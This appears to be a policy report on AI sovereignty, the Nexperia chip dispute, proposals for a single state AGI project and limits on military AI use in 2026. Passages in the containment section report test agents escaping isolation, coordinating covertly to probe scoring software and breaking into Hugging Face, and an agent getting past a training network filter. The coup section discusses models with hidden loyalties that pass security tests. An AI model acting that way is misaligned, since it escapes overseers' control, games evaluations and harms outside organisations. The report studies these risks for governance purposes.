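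In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral that gives all the armed services and several related public bodies access to the company's models. The models run on infrastructure under French control, and the ministry's own AI agency supervises the work. No American official could switch them off, whereas an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw Fable. But Mistral trains on Nvidia chips, so France still depends on American permission for the hardware to train the next model.

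Japan is trying to regain a link it lost decades ago. Eight large companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, founded Rapidus in 2022 to make chips at close to TSMC's level. The government plans to bring its total funding for the company to about ¥2.9 trillion (roughly $19 billion) by March 2028. Part of that money buys shares, including a golden share with a veto over important decisions. The veto gives Japan protection against a foreign takeover, which the US government did not get when it bought its stake in Intel. The veto's value depends on whether the factory succeeds. Mass production is due to start in 2027, and Rapidus must still find enough customers.

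### Nexperia: what the Dutch state took

The five governments in the cases above deal mostly with companies, or parts of companies, within their borders. Nexperia, by contrast, is based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, but its production was outside the Netherlands. It makes diodes, transistors and simple logic chips, so it has no direct part in frontier AI. But it is the best recent test of what happens when a government takes control of a chip company with factories in several countries.

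The Chinese company Wingtech has owned Nexperia since 2019. Nexperia makes many of its components in Europe and sends them to China for finishing. According to S&P Global, Wingtech's chair said that about 80% of finished output capacity was in mainland China in mid-2025. One plant, in Dongguan, accounted for 70%.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act of 1952. Article 2 lets a minister preparing for an emergency require the holder of goods to preserve them or keep them where they are. No Dutch government had used this power before, according to *Government intervention*, a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff. Karremans applied it to a company's management. He accused its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, of improperly transferring production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company Zhang owned.

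The order covered Nexperia and about 30 subsidiaries around the world, according to the Chinese news site Jiemian. For a year, they could not change their assets, intellectual property, operations or staff without permission. Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025) gives relocating parts of the company and firing executives as examples of such changes. The minister could block or reverse a decision if it might harm the company, its future as a European enterprise, or Europe's supply, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). The minister could use these powers to stop a machine from leaving Hamburg, but not to make a factory in Dongguan ship anything.

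A week later, the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that deals with company disputes, suspended Zhang. Some of Nexperia's own directors had asked it to investigate. The court also appointed a director with a deciding vote and placed all but one of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) says that this was an ordinary company law procedure and that ministers had no part in it. But the two cases overlapped, because one of the court's reasons was that Nexperia had failed to keep commitments it had made to the government.

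American export controls contributed to the crisis. The United States had put Wingtech on its Entity List in December 2024. On 29 September 2025, the day before the Dutch order, it extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, including Nexperia. The Enterprise Chamber later found signs that Zhang had changed the company's strategy under the threat of such sanctions, without consulting colleagues. IO+'s *Dutch court orders investigation over Nexperia's conduct* (2026) reports that Zhang's lawyer told the court Nexperia had explored selling its European factories to avoid the sanctions.

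### China's reply and the effect on supply

On 4 October, more than a week before the Dutch government made its order public, China's commerce ministry responded by banning Nexperia's Chinese operations and their subcontractors from exporting certain finished parts. China's control over the last step of production was enough to stop most deliveries, even though the Dutch state controlled the headquarters.

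Carmakers suffered first. Nexperia's parts are cheap and other companies make similar ones, but a carmaker has to requalify and safety-test an electronic control unit before using a substitute. Honda closed its plant in Mexico on 28 October and halved output at its Canadian factory, and the European car industry's main lobby group warned that its members might have to stop production within days, according to Transport Topics. Honda expected to make 110,000 fewer vehicles because of the crisis, according to Automotive Logistics' *Semiconductor supply chain disruption*.

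The Netherlands did not settle the dispute alone. President Trump and President Xi met in late October, and on 1 November China announced it would exempt some of the chips. On 19 November Karremans suspended his order as a "constructive step". Beijing called this only a first step and wanted him to withdraw the order altogether. Nexperia still had to tell the minister if it moved production equipment or knowledge between sites. Some early reports said the Dutch government had given the company back to its owner, but the court's measures still applied, and Calatayud and Kirby (2025) had to correct this in *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner*.

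By then the company had split. Its Dutch headquarters had stopped sending wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, to the Dongguan plant, saying the Chinese unit was ignoring its instructions. China's export ban had ended, but the plant had too few wafers to process.

Each half of Nexperia has since been building what it lost. The Chinese arm said in November 2026 that it had a complete local supply chain, including Chinese wafers, though it was still moving products over. It claimed to deliver some parts in 4–6 weeks, down from 12–16, according to ABC Color's *Nexperia China asegura que cadena local de producción de chips abarca todos* (2026). The Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. Its revenue grew 9.3% in the third quarter of 2026, to $389 million, as Nieuws.nl's *Nexperia ziet omzet verder groeien na breuk met Chinese tak* (2026) reports. For comparison,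 the undivided company sold about $2 billion of chips in 2024, or roughly $500 million a quarter.

### Two countries' courts and one company

The minister's order could last at most a year, so it should have expired at the end of September 2026, but the court's measures remain in force. In February the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation into possible mismanagement, and the officials it appointed still run the company.

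Chinese courts have issued orders in Wingtech's favor. In August, one froze Nexperia assets worth 2.14 billion yuan (about $320 million) in a case where Wingtech is seeking 8 billion yuan. On 2 November, a Dongguan court barred several of Nexperia's managers and companies from selling shares, assets or intellectual property, with fines of 100,000 yuan a day. In Amsterdam, Nexperia is claiming $2 billion from Wingtech and others for setting up a competing supply chain, according to Infobae's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia* (2026).

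The Enterprise Chamber responded on 11 November by ordering Wingtech to drop two of its claims in Dongguan. One demanded that Wingtech receive all the shares in Nexperia's main Dutch company for free if the Dutch investigation continued. The Chamber also barred Wingtech from using the Dongguan ruling to block sales or partnerships. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that fines could total €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the Chamber's ruling has no legal effect in China.

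How the dispute will end is unclear. Wingtech says the officials proposed a "Two Circles" plan, under which Wingtech would keep the Chinese business and outside investors would take control of the rest. Wingtech called this expropriation. The officials deny attempting expropriation or now seeking to divide Nexperia, although they are asking investors about buying a stake. Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, told Reuters that the halves could still reunite and that Wingtech should receive fair compensation if they do not, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *安世半导体CEO：仍有可能与中国业务重新整合* (2026).

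Karremans could fairly claim that the intervention kept European factories and know-how in Europe, as he intended. If the allegations against Zhang are true, Europe might have lost them had he done nothing. But his government also wanted to secure the supply of chips, and the order led to the shortage it was meant to prevent. It is hard to say how much of the later split the minister caused, since the court removed Zhang independently and the American rule would have put pressure on the company anyway.

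Britain had an easier task when it blocked Nexperia's purchase of Newport Wafer Fab, a chip factory in Wales, on national security grounds, because the whole plant was in Britain. A government that took over an AI chip company would be closer to the Dutch position, because such a company may design its chips in one country, have them made in Taiwan and buy the memory from South Korea.

### How allies reacted when the American models disappeared

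The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos gave most states their first proof that they could lose access to a frontier model overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski report that France's president said publicly that no government in Europe could rely on a model that someone else might suddenly withdraw. They also describe a wider rush to find alternative suppliers and ways to spread the risk. Buying through a large cloud company gave no protection because the order bound Anthropic, so its models disappeared from every cloud at once.

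It is harder to show that allies changed their spending, because the largest programmes were under way before June. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly committed about $148 billion to AI at home and abroad since early 2024. The British government had already promised £2 billion to expand public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, and in April 2026 it launched a £500 million fund for domestic AI companies. The withdrawal gave these governments a better argument for spending they had already committed to.

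### What sovereignty costs

A state without a frontier developer can buy several kinds of independence for far less than the price of a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski, who are computing specialists at the University of Surrey, give rough costs:

| What the state wants | Indicative cost | Main remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|
| To run models at home for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Imported chips |
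| To control its own data and audit the systems it uses | Modest, mostly legal work | Suppliers' cooperation |
| To adapt open-weight models to its language and needs | Under $10 million per model | Whoever publishes the original model |
| To test models and train people to operate them | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Staff who may emigrate |
| To train a frontier model | $1–3 billion per model by late 2027, besides the computers | Chips, skilled staff and power |

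The last row is out of reach for nearly everyone, mainly because the spending has to be repeated. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3–5 billion and needs 130–180 megawatts of electricity. A one-gigawatt data centre costs close to $40 billion. The cost of the final training run for a leading model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. If that trend continued, a country that matched the leaders once would have to spend more than forty times as much to match them again three years later.

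Meanwhile, older capabilities become cheap to reproduce. Better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which cuts it to about a twentieth over three years. A state can therefore always afford to build a model that matches one from a few years ago. Such a model may be enough for sorting security alerts or reviewing code, but it is a poor defence against an attacker with a current model.

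**Running models at home** is the option that matters most to a defence ministry, because secret data can stay in the country and the models can keep working if a foreign supplier withdraws. France's agreement with Mistral is one example. Britain is also paying for this kind of independence. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, roughly a thirtieth of what a single frontier training cluster uses, and a group of British firms planned a late-2026 release of an open-weight national model trained on it. Britain's official plans don't claim the model will match those of the leading laboratories.

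**An open-weight reserve** is a stock of downloaded models that the state keeps on its own machines. Storing the files is easy, but running them takes hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its developer recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. The cluster figure above implies a price of $30,000–50,000 per chip, so the smallest recommended installation would cost about $2–3 million. A whole government would need many of these installations.

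The supply of new open models also depends on political decisions. In July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. A group representing 179 start-up founders and companies objected, as did Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others, who argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly arguing for limits. Beijing could also stop the releases. A state that relies on a foreign website to host its reserve model could lose access to the model, so Woodward and Rogoyski recommend storing the weights within the country and regularly practising the switch to them.

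**Pooled computing** lets countries share a machine that none could afford alone. The European Union wants to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each. Even five would hold fewer processors in total than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, which has about 550,000. Europe would also have to import the processors and pay about twice the American price for electricity. Members would need to agree on who uses the machine first in a crisis, which may be hard when all their armed forces want it.

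### Whether a promise of access can be trusted

Governments cannot buy continued access to the newest American models, so they have to negotiate for it. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest asking for published grounds for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and a remedy if access ends. Governments may have to make political concessions in return. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in exchange for chips and a planned five-gigawatt data-centre site.

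States that hold a link of the chain can bargain with it. Woodward and Rogoyski mention ASML and TSMC as strengths that dependent countries could bring to negotiations. But a threat to withhold ASML's machines would be hard to carry out. ASML makes the light source for its most advanced machines in San Diego, so the United States could stop production in return. The disruption would also hurt chip factories that supply Europe.

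The Pentagon's security-of-supply agreements with Britain, the Netherlands, Japan and other allies offer a model for a milder arrangement. Each side agrees to consider the other's requests for priority deliveries, but the agreements are not legally binding. A similar promise about AI models would have another weakness, because the Commerce Department did not need the Pentagon's approval to issue the June order. An ally's armed forces would need a commitment from the department that can cut off their access.

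## Would one state-run project be safer than several private laboratories?

On present evidence, a single state-run project would probably not be safer than several private laboratories. It might protect its models better against foreign spies, but the government could get much of that protection by helping the laboratories and requiring strict security. A single project would put the most capable AI under one chain of command, and nobody has yet explained convincingly what would restrain the people at the top.

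The debate is mostly about systems that do not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at nearly all mental work, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds them.

### The case for a single project

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness: IV. The Project* that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also thinks it is the least bad option. He argues that if superintelligence could make the whole US arsenal obsolete within years, start-ups should not control it any more than they should control nuclear weapons. He also thinks that private laboratories cannot keep out Chinese intelligence, and that commercial rivalry would push them through the most dangerous stage of development before they had solved its safety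 problems.

Aschenbrenner thinks the laboratories might merge, more or less voluntarily, in a joint venture with cloud companies and the government. He doesn't expect a conventional nationalisation, and suggests the laboratories might deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and companies would develop civilian uses once the danger had passed. He admits he is not confident a government project would be competent, but he thinks start-ups would be worse.

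MeriTalk reports that in November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended to Congress a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, the first of its 32 recommendations. The commission also wanted long contracts for leading AI and cloud companies, and DX, the top priority rating, for what those companies need. Despite the name, this is closer to a heavily funded race among contractors than to a single project, and its aim was to reach AGI first. The commission can only advise, and its mandate, according to its *2024 Executive Summary* (2024), is to report on the security effects of trade with China.

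The government might be able to centralise development without taking over any company. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that it could use the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. This would stretch the Act much further than an order for a few thousand chips. The president would probably have to make formal findings of scarcity, and the companies would almost certainly sue.

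President Trump has said he will not nationalise the laboratories, but The Cairo Review lists four things that could push Washington towards a takeover: a model with alarming abilities, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a Chinese breakthrough. It treats Anthropic's Mythos as an early example of an alarming model.

### Is one project harder to steal from?

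*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. Outsiders cannot check this, but the laboratories' defences looked weak when they were assessed two years ago. RAND grades the protection of model weights from 1 to 5, and only the top two levels are meant to stop a determined state. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that no company met even level 3, so a criminal gang or a disloyal employee might have been able to steal the weights.

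At the highest security levels, staff might need US citizenship, permission to travel, and clearance from investigators who ask about their finances and sex lives. They might also have to work in small, windowless rooms without their phones. Belfield expects such rules to severely affect recruitment and the speed of research. A laboratory that adopted them alone would fall behind its rivals, and could break discrimination law by turning away foreigners without a government order. The state can solve this problem without merging the laboratories, by imposing the same rules on all of them at once.

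A merger would improve security if the government could properly protect one project but not three or four. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, sees no reason in principle why the government could not protect several, though its authors say they are not security experts. They think a single project's model weights would be harder to steal, because it would have fewer systems to defend and more money to spend on security. But spies would also try harder and start earlier. If the project grew very large, it might have as many staff and buildings to watch as the separate laboratories did.

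Foreign rivals could not use distillation to copy a closed project's model, because they could not query it. Security rules cannot give a commercial laboratory this protection. But a closed project would lose the customers who pay for the research.

Governments also lose secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed information about its work to the Soviet Union. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that had apparently come from the National Security Agency. Other attackers then used one of these tools in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

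### What the Hugging Face breach shows about containment

A laboratory also has to stop its own models from getting out, and OpenAI failed to do this in July 2026. It was testing the hacking skills of AI agents in an environment that should have been sealed off. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring software worked.

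On 20 July, OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public. Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, so the problem evidently affected more than one company.

These incidents are good evidence that private laboratories contain capable agents poorly, but not that a state project would do better. No government has publicly documented a comparable test. A state project would need to test the same abilities, probably with many of the same engineers. Its networks might be better isolated, but its secrecy could make mistakes harder to find and correct. After the July breach, the victim was free to go public, and METR and another outside group published what they had learned.

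### Would it slow the race?

Merging the American laboratories would end the commercial race between them, though teams within the project might still compete. Forethought thinks the benefit is smaller than it appears, because regulation could also restrain separate companies and because some rivalry is useful. Competitors examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. For example, researchers at Amazon, which has its own AI business, found the way round Fable's safeguards.

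In 2026 several people in the AI industry asked for development to slow down. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, warning that AI could kill all humans, and employees who had recently left AI laboratories testified to the New York City Council in October. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed placing outside evaluators in the laboratories, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry did not need to coordinate a slowdown.

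Some laboratories have also slowed down voluntarily. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It stopped much more of it in September, after an agent got past a network filter during training. These pauses followed embarrassing failures, so they are weak evidence that a company would stop before anything went wrong.

Trump rejected the calls for restraint. According to Axios, he said the only guardrail AI needs is a "strong and smart" president. Later in September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

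Trump's refusal to slow down weakens an important argument for centralising. Aschenbrenner wants one authority that could use part of the American lead to solve safety problems, because separate companies find it hard to agree to do this. A state-run project would give that decision to the president, and in autumn 2026 the heads of the two leading laboratories were more willing to slow down than he was. Their motives may be mixed, since a company that is ahead can gain from an agreement that keeps everyone at the same pace. Another president might decide differently, and so might Trump after a disaster. But the companies' willingness to pause would matter much less once they no longer controlled the training.

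Supporters of a merger also expect it to increase the American lead over China, which could make it safer to slow down later. By Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, merging the five largest American laboratories would give the project about three and a half times as much computing power as OpenAI alone. The cost of the leading training runs grows by about that factor every year, so the merger would bring a large, one-time gain. To use all of this computing power for research, the project would have to stop serving customers.

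Forethought expects China to respond to a merged American project by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal American models, and says it might even blockade Taiwan. Chinese companies have too little computing power to match such a project easily, which supports the case for centralising, but China would not need many chips to impose a blockade or steal a model. A president who had justified the project as a race against China would also find it politically difficult to pause it, even with a long lead.

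### Who could refuse an order?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, sets out the main argument against concentrating control. It begins with the people whose cooperation a coup requires. A president who wants to stay in power after losing an election needs soldiers to occupy buildings, police to arrest opponents, officials to keep the government running, and technicians to keep its networks working. Any of them can refuse, delay or warn the public, and a plotter who expects too many refusals will probably not try.

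Advanced AI could make these people unnecessary, because a leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader alone. The head of an AI project could also give a model a hidden loyalty. The model could then pass security tests, be installed in military robots, and later help its maker seize power. Or a small group could keep the best model to itself and use it for hacking, planning, persuasion and weapons design until nobody could resist the group.

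This risk depends on AI that can do most of the work of an army or a ministry, which today's models cannot do. But a government would have to put safeguards in place before such systems arrived, because afterwards the person in control of them could block new safeguards.

Aschenbrenner worries about coups too, but he fears that the chief executive of a private laboratory could carry one out. He would rather rely on the institutions that have kept the US armed forces under democratic control, including generals who refuse illegal orders. Their refusal is a safeguard only while orders have to pass through them. If a president could command a largely automated force directly, a general's refusal might change nothing.

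Having several laboratories provides a check that a single project would remove. Engineers at a rival company might detect a hidden loyalty in a model, and a model as good as the coup plotter's could help others resist. Competition also gives each company a reason to sell its best models instead of keeping them for a few insiders. A chief executive who planned a coup would face the government as well as the other laboratories. These checks would fail if one company got far ahead, or if a president could order all the companies to hand over their models.

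Davidson and his co-authors want AI developers to adopt and enforce rules against helping with a coup, check models for hidden loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. The Pentagon partly did the last of these in 2026 when it signed agreements with eight companies, although its stated reason was to avoid depending on one supplier.

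Forethought suggests further limits on a single project. Many companies could adapt its models and sell access to them, and the law could stop the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. But Forethought doubts that these limits would last, because a state monopoly, unlike a private company, would have no competitors to take its customers if it stopped sharing its models.

This danger is the main reason Forethought's best guess is that centralising would probably do more harm than good, though it calls the question very uncertain. Forethought puts the risk of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control at less than 10%. Someone who thinks that risk is much higher could reasonably accept a greater risk of dictatorship to reduce it, but only if a single project would be more careful.

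### Would it build better AI?

The R Street Institute argues that competition is how an industry discovers which ideas work. It points out that some of today's leading AI companies were unknown to the public a few years ago, so officials who had picked one national project then might have left them out. A single project could run several teams, but the same leaders would decide which team got the computers. R Street also quotes Greg Lukianoff, who heads a free speech organisation, warning that a government monopoly on advanced AI could "distort the production of knowledge itself".

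History only partly supports R Street. A telephone monopoly invented the transistor, though many competing firms turned it into an industry. A state project built the atomic bomb, but it had a fixed goal, unlike AI research.

A national project would have particular trouble with foreign staff, as Anthropic did during the ban of June 2026. If it required citizenship, it would lose them permanently unless it made exceptions that weakened its security.

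The main technical argument for a single project is that training runs may become so expensive that only one organisation could afford them. Forethought replies that two projects can still cover their costs if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. Investors have so far been willing to fund several laboratories, but this could change if costs keep rising faster than income.

### An allied partnership

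Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading companies. The partners would jointly buy a new generation of chips, train one frontier model on them as a trial, and expand the project if the trial worked. Later they might absorb the remaining private projects by directing chip sales to the partnership. The computers would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them. The US government would make the final decisions, but allies could object or leave.

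Belfield ranks this against a purely private and a purely national project, with 1 as the best:

| Property | Private | National | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These are one researcher's judgements, not measurements. If all seven properties counted equally, the partnership would easily come first with 10 points, and the private and national projects would tie with 16 each (lower is better). But the partnership comes last on feasibility, and its other strengths are no use if nobody can carry it out.

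Belfield models the project on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and the United States gets the aircraft first. That programme is also notorious for delays and overspending. Allies have one source of influence, since the project would need Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. They also have a new reason for caution because Washington's June 2026 order cut off their access to American models without warning.

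A partnership would make it harder to plan in secret, because more governments and companies would have to know. Belfield thinks this could also reassure China that no single leader was about to launch a surprise attack. This protection is limited if Washington makes the decisions and holds the computers. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores the broader idea of governments developing AGI together, but describes most of the work as unfinished and says its researchers do not plan to continue it.

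### Deterrence instead of a merger

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an American Manhattan Project for AI would be dangerous because China could see it coming. A state that expected a rival to gain permanent dominance would try to stop that rival. It might spy on the project, then damage its training runs through cyber attacks, and finally bomb its data centres. The paper calls the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each side holds back because it expects the other to sabotage any attempt to get decisively ahead.

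They want governments to stabilise this stand-off by explaining in advance how they would respond, building large data centres away from cities, and allowing some inspection. The scheme does not require changing who owns the laboratories, and it could restrain a national project, an allied one or a private company.

Deterrence would be harder to maintain with AI than with nuclear weapons. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but a better training method may leave no visible sign, and governments may disagree about what counts as a bid for dominance. They would also need to find out quickly who was behind an attack. OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack to conclude that its own agents were probably responsible. In a crisis, a government facing a similar attack on its data centre might blame a foreign state and retaliate before anyone found the real cause.

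## Who should set the limits on military use, the supplier or the state?

Congress is best placed to limit how the US armed forces use AI, but by early December 2026 it had not decided whether to allow either of the uses that Anthropic refused. The Pentagon's own policy allows autonomous weapons under certain conditions, and the law allows a lot of surveillance with purchased data. A supplier that agrees to "all lawful uses" therefore leaves most of these decisions to the Pentagon.

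### The case for elected officials and commanders

Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, argued in February 2026 that Congress, the president and government agencies make the rules. He said it was undemocratic to let "any one company dictate a new set of policies" on top of those rules, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). He agreed that military AI needs safeguards, but wanted them designed for military work. Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, but have no such power over Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

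Someone also has to interpret a supplier's limits during an operation. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, asked what would count as "autonomous" or "defensive". For example, a rule that allows only defensive systems might or might not allow an aircraft carrier stationed off a hostile coast. A supplier that answers such questions takes part in military decisions, but if the commander answers them, the limit is only as strict as the commander wants. Luckey has an interest in the outcome because he sells autonomous weapons, but the problem is real. With eight suppliers on the classified networks, officers might also have to learn eight sets of terms.

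In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson endorses Luckey's argument but bases his own on power. Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson argues that if AI becomes that powerful, a company that decides how to use it could rival the state, and no government would tolerate that. Unless the company accepted a subordinate position, he argues, the government would destroy it or remove its leader.

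This is more a prediction of what governments will do than a justification for it. Thompson admits that today's models do not rival the US military. He is also uneasy about AI surveillance and wants new laws and stronger oversight to deal with it. In reply to the democratic argument, the podcaster Robert Wiblin says that people may judge the result of a process as well as the process itself. On this view, someone can believe that elected officials should usually decide and still refuse to help with something gravely harmful.

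### The case for a supplier's right to refuse

Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI action plan, thinks the Pentagon was free to cancel Anthropic's contract but objects to what it did next. In an interview with EconTalk (2026), an economics podcast, he said the government was setting terms by itself and then trying to destroy a company that declined them. He argues that foreign customers trust American technology companies partly because those companies, unlike Chinese ones, are not seen as assets of the military.

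Ball also wrote that he could no longer recommend investing in American AI, according to Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Murder’*. Anthropic's stock market listing in November raised a record sum, so investors evidently disagreed, at least once a court had removed the broadest measures against the company.

"All lawful uses" is less neutral than it sounds, because someone has to decide what is lawful. Ball points out that the administration decides first, and its view stands until a court or someone else stops it. Courts seldom see classified operations. He also says that procurement experts consider the phrase abnormal, and that missile contracts contain nothing like it. Software is a better comparison than missiles, because a government owns the missiles it buys, while software licences often restrict use. *The Trump Administration Is Trying To Make an Example* (2026), from the left-leaning Center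 for American Progress, similarly treats setting terms for one's own product as an ordinary business right.

Thompson and Ball agree that the Pentagon is free to drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes and buy from another. The question is harder when the supplier can't be replaced. In February 2026 Claude was the only frontier model available for classified work, so Anthropic's refusal came close to a veto. Now that the Pentagon has agreements with several other suppliers, one company's refusal matters much less, and the government has less reason to punish it.

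### The case for legislation

David Gantt, a Harvard law student, agrees with both of Anthropic's limits but thinks the company should not set them. In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* (Gantt, 2026), he argues that a new chief executive or board could drop contractual limits without telling the public, and that shareholders might press for it. The founders' voting majority gives Anthropic some protection from shareholders, but the founders could change their own minds. Gantt notes that Anthropic had already weakened its main safety policy because competitors were moving ahead.

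He also worries that private limits reduce the pressure for public ones. If the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, he writes, no legislator would have held a hearing. He prefers the example of the 1970s, when a Senate committee exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI, and Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. Senators introduced several bills on military AI after the 2026 dispute became public, which partly supports his view. But the dispute became public because a supplier refused, so a private limit can also lead to legislation.

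Anthropic wants Congress to act. Amodei argued for formal rules in a 28 February interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). The White House proposed a national AI law in March, but it would mostly override state laws without adding much federal regulation, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless*.

Legislation is slow, and government lawyers can interpret it broadly in secret, as they did with the phone records programme that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. A law on military AI would need people with security clearances, such as inspectors general and congressional staff, to check whether the Pentagon obeys it.

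### What the rules say about autonomous weapons

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...", but the directive does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

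Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review in urgent cases. Some weapons are exempt, including human-supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks.

Michael was right that rules already exist, but they are the Pentagon's own and it can rewrite them. He gave the example of a drone swarm that attacks a base too fast for people to react. This is a weak argument for removing Anthropic's limit, because the directive already allows supervised base defences, and armed forces have used automatic guns against missiles for decades without language models.

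On 19 May 2026 Michael told senators that the 2023 directive "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from the war with Iran. It still applied in July. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that the Pentagon wanted to increase the budget of its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in a year. In early December the Pentagon set out a timetable for establishing a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, although support in Congress looked weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

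A treaty is unlikely to settle the question soon. Talks in Geneva in November 2026 ended with an agreement to "elaborate" rules on autonomous weapons by 2028, but the rules may not be binding. The United States had proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding text, according to Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*.

### What the law allows with purchased data

American agencies generally need a court order to tap an American's phone, but they can buy a lot of information about that person. Many phone apps collect their users' locations, and companies sell the records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a long record of a phone's movements from a phone company. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think the ruling applied to data it bought. The National Security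 Agency, also part of the Pentagon, confirmed in 2024 that it buys some records of Americans' internet use.

The Center for American Progress wrote that mass surveillance of Americans would be illegal anyway. That is true of wiretapping without a court order, but much less clear for purchased records. Ball says that the use of commercially available data does not count as surveillance in many areas of national security law.

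Until recently, the main limit on surveillance using purchased data was staff time. Suppose an analyst needs a working day to piece together one person's movements and contacts. A thousand analysts could cover about 250,000 people a year, so an agency would save the effort for important targets. A model that does the same work in minutes could cover most of the country. Intelligence agencies have internal rules for sensitive purchased data, but the executive branch wrote them and can change them.

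In April 2024 the House passed a bill that would have stopped agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended. OpenAI says the Pentagon has accepted a contract term that bars deliberate surveillance of Americans with purchased data. If so, the Pentagon will accept some limits from a supplier, even if Michael objects to the principle.

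### What Congress has proposed

Congress already requires the Pentagon to report changes to Directive 3000.09 and to report regularly on the autonomous weapons it approves. These laws do not limit the weapons.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would turn the directive's review process into law and define more fully what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would have to keep records of how it selects targets. The draft would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets.

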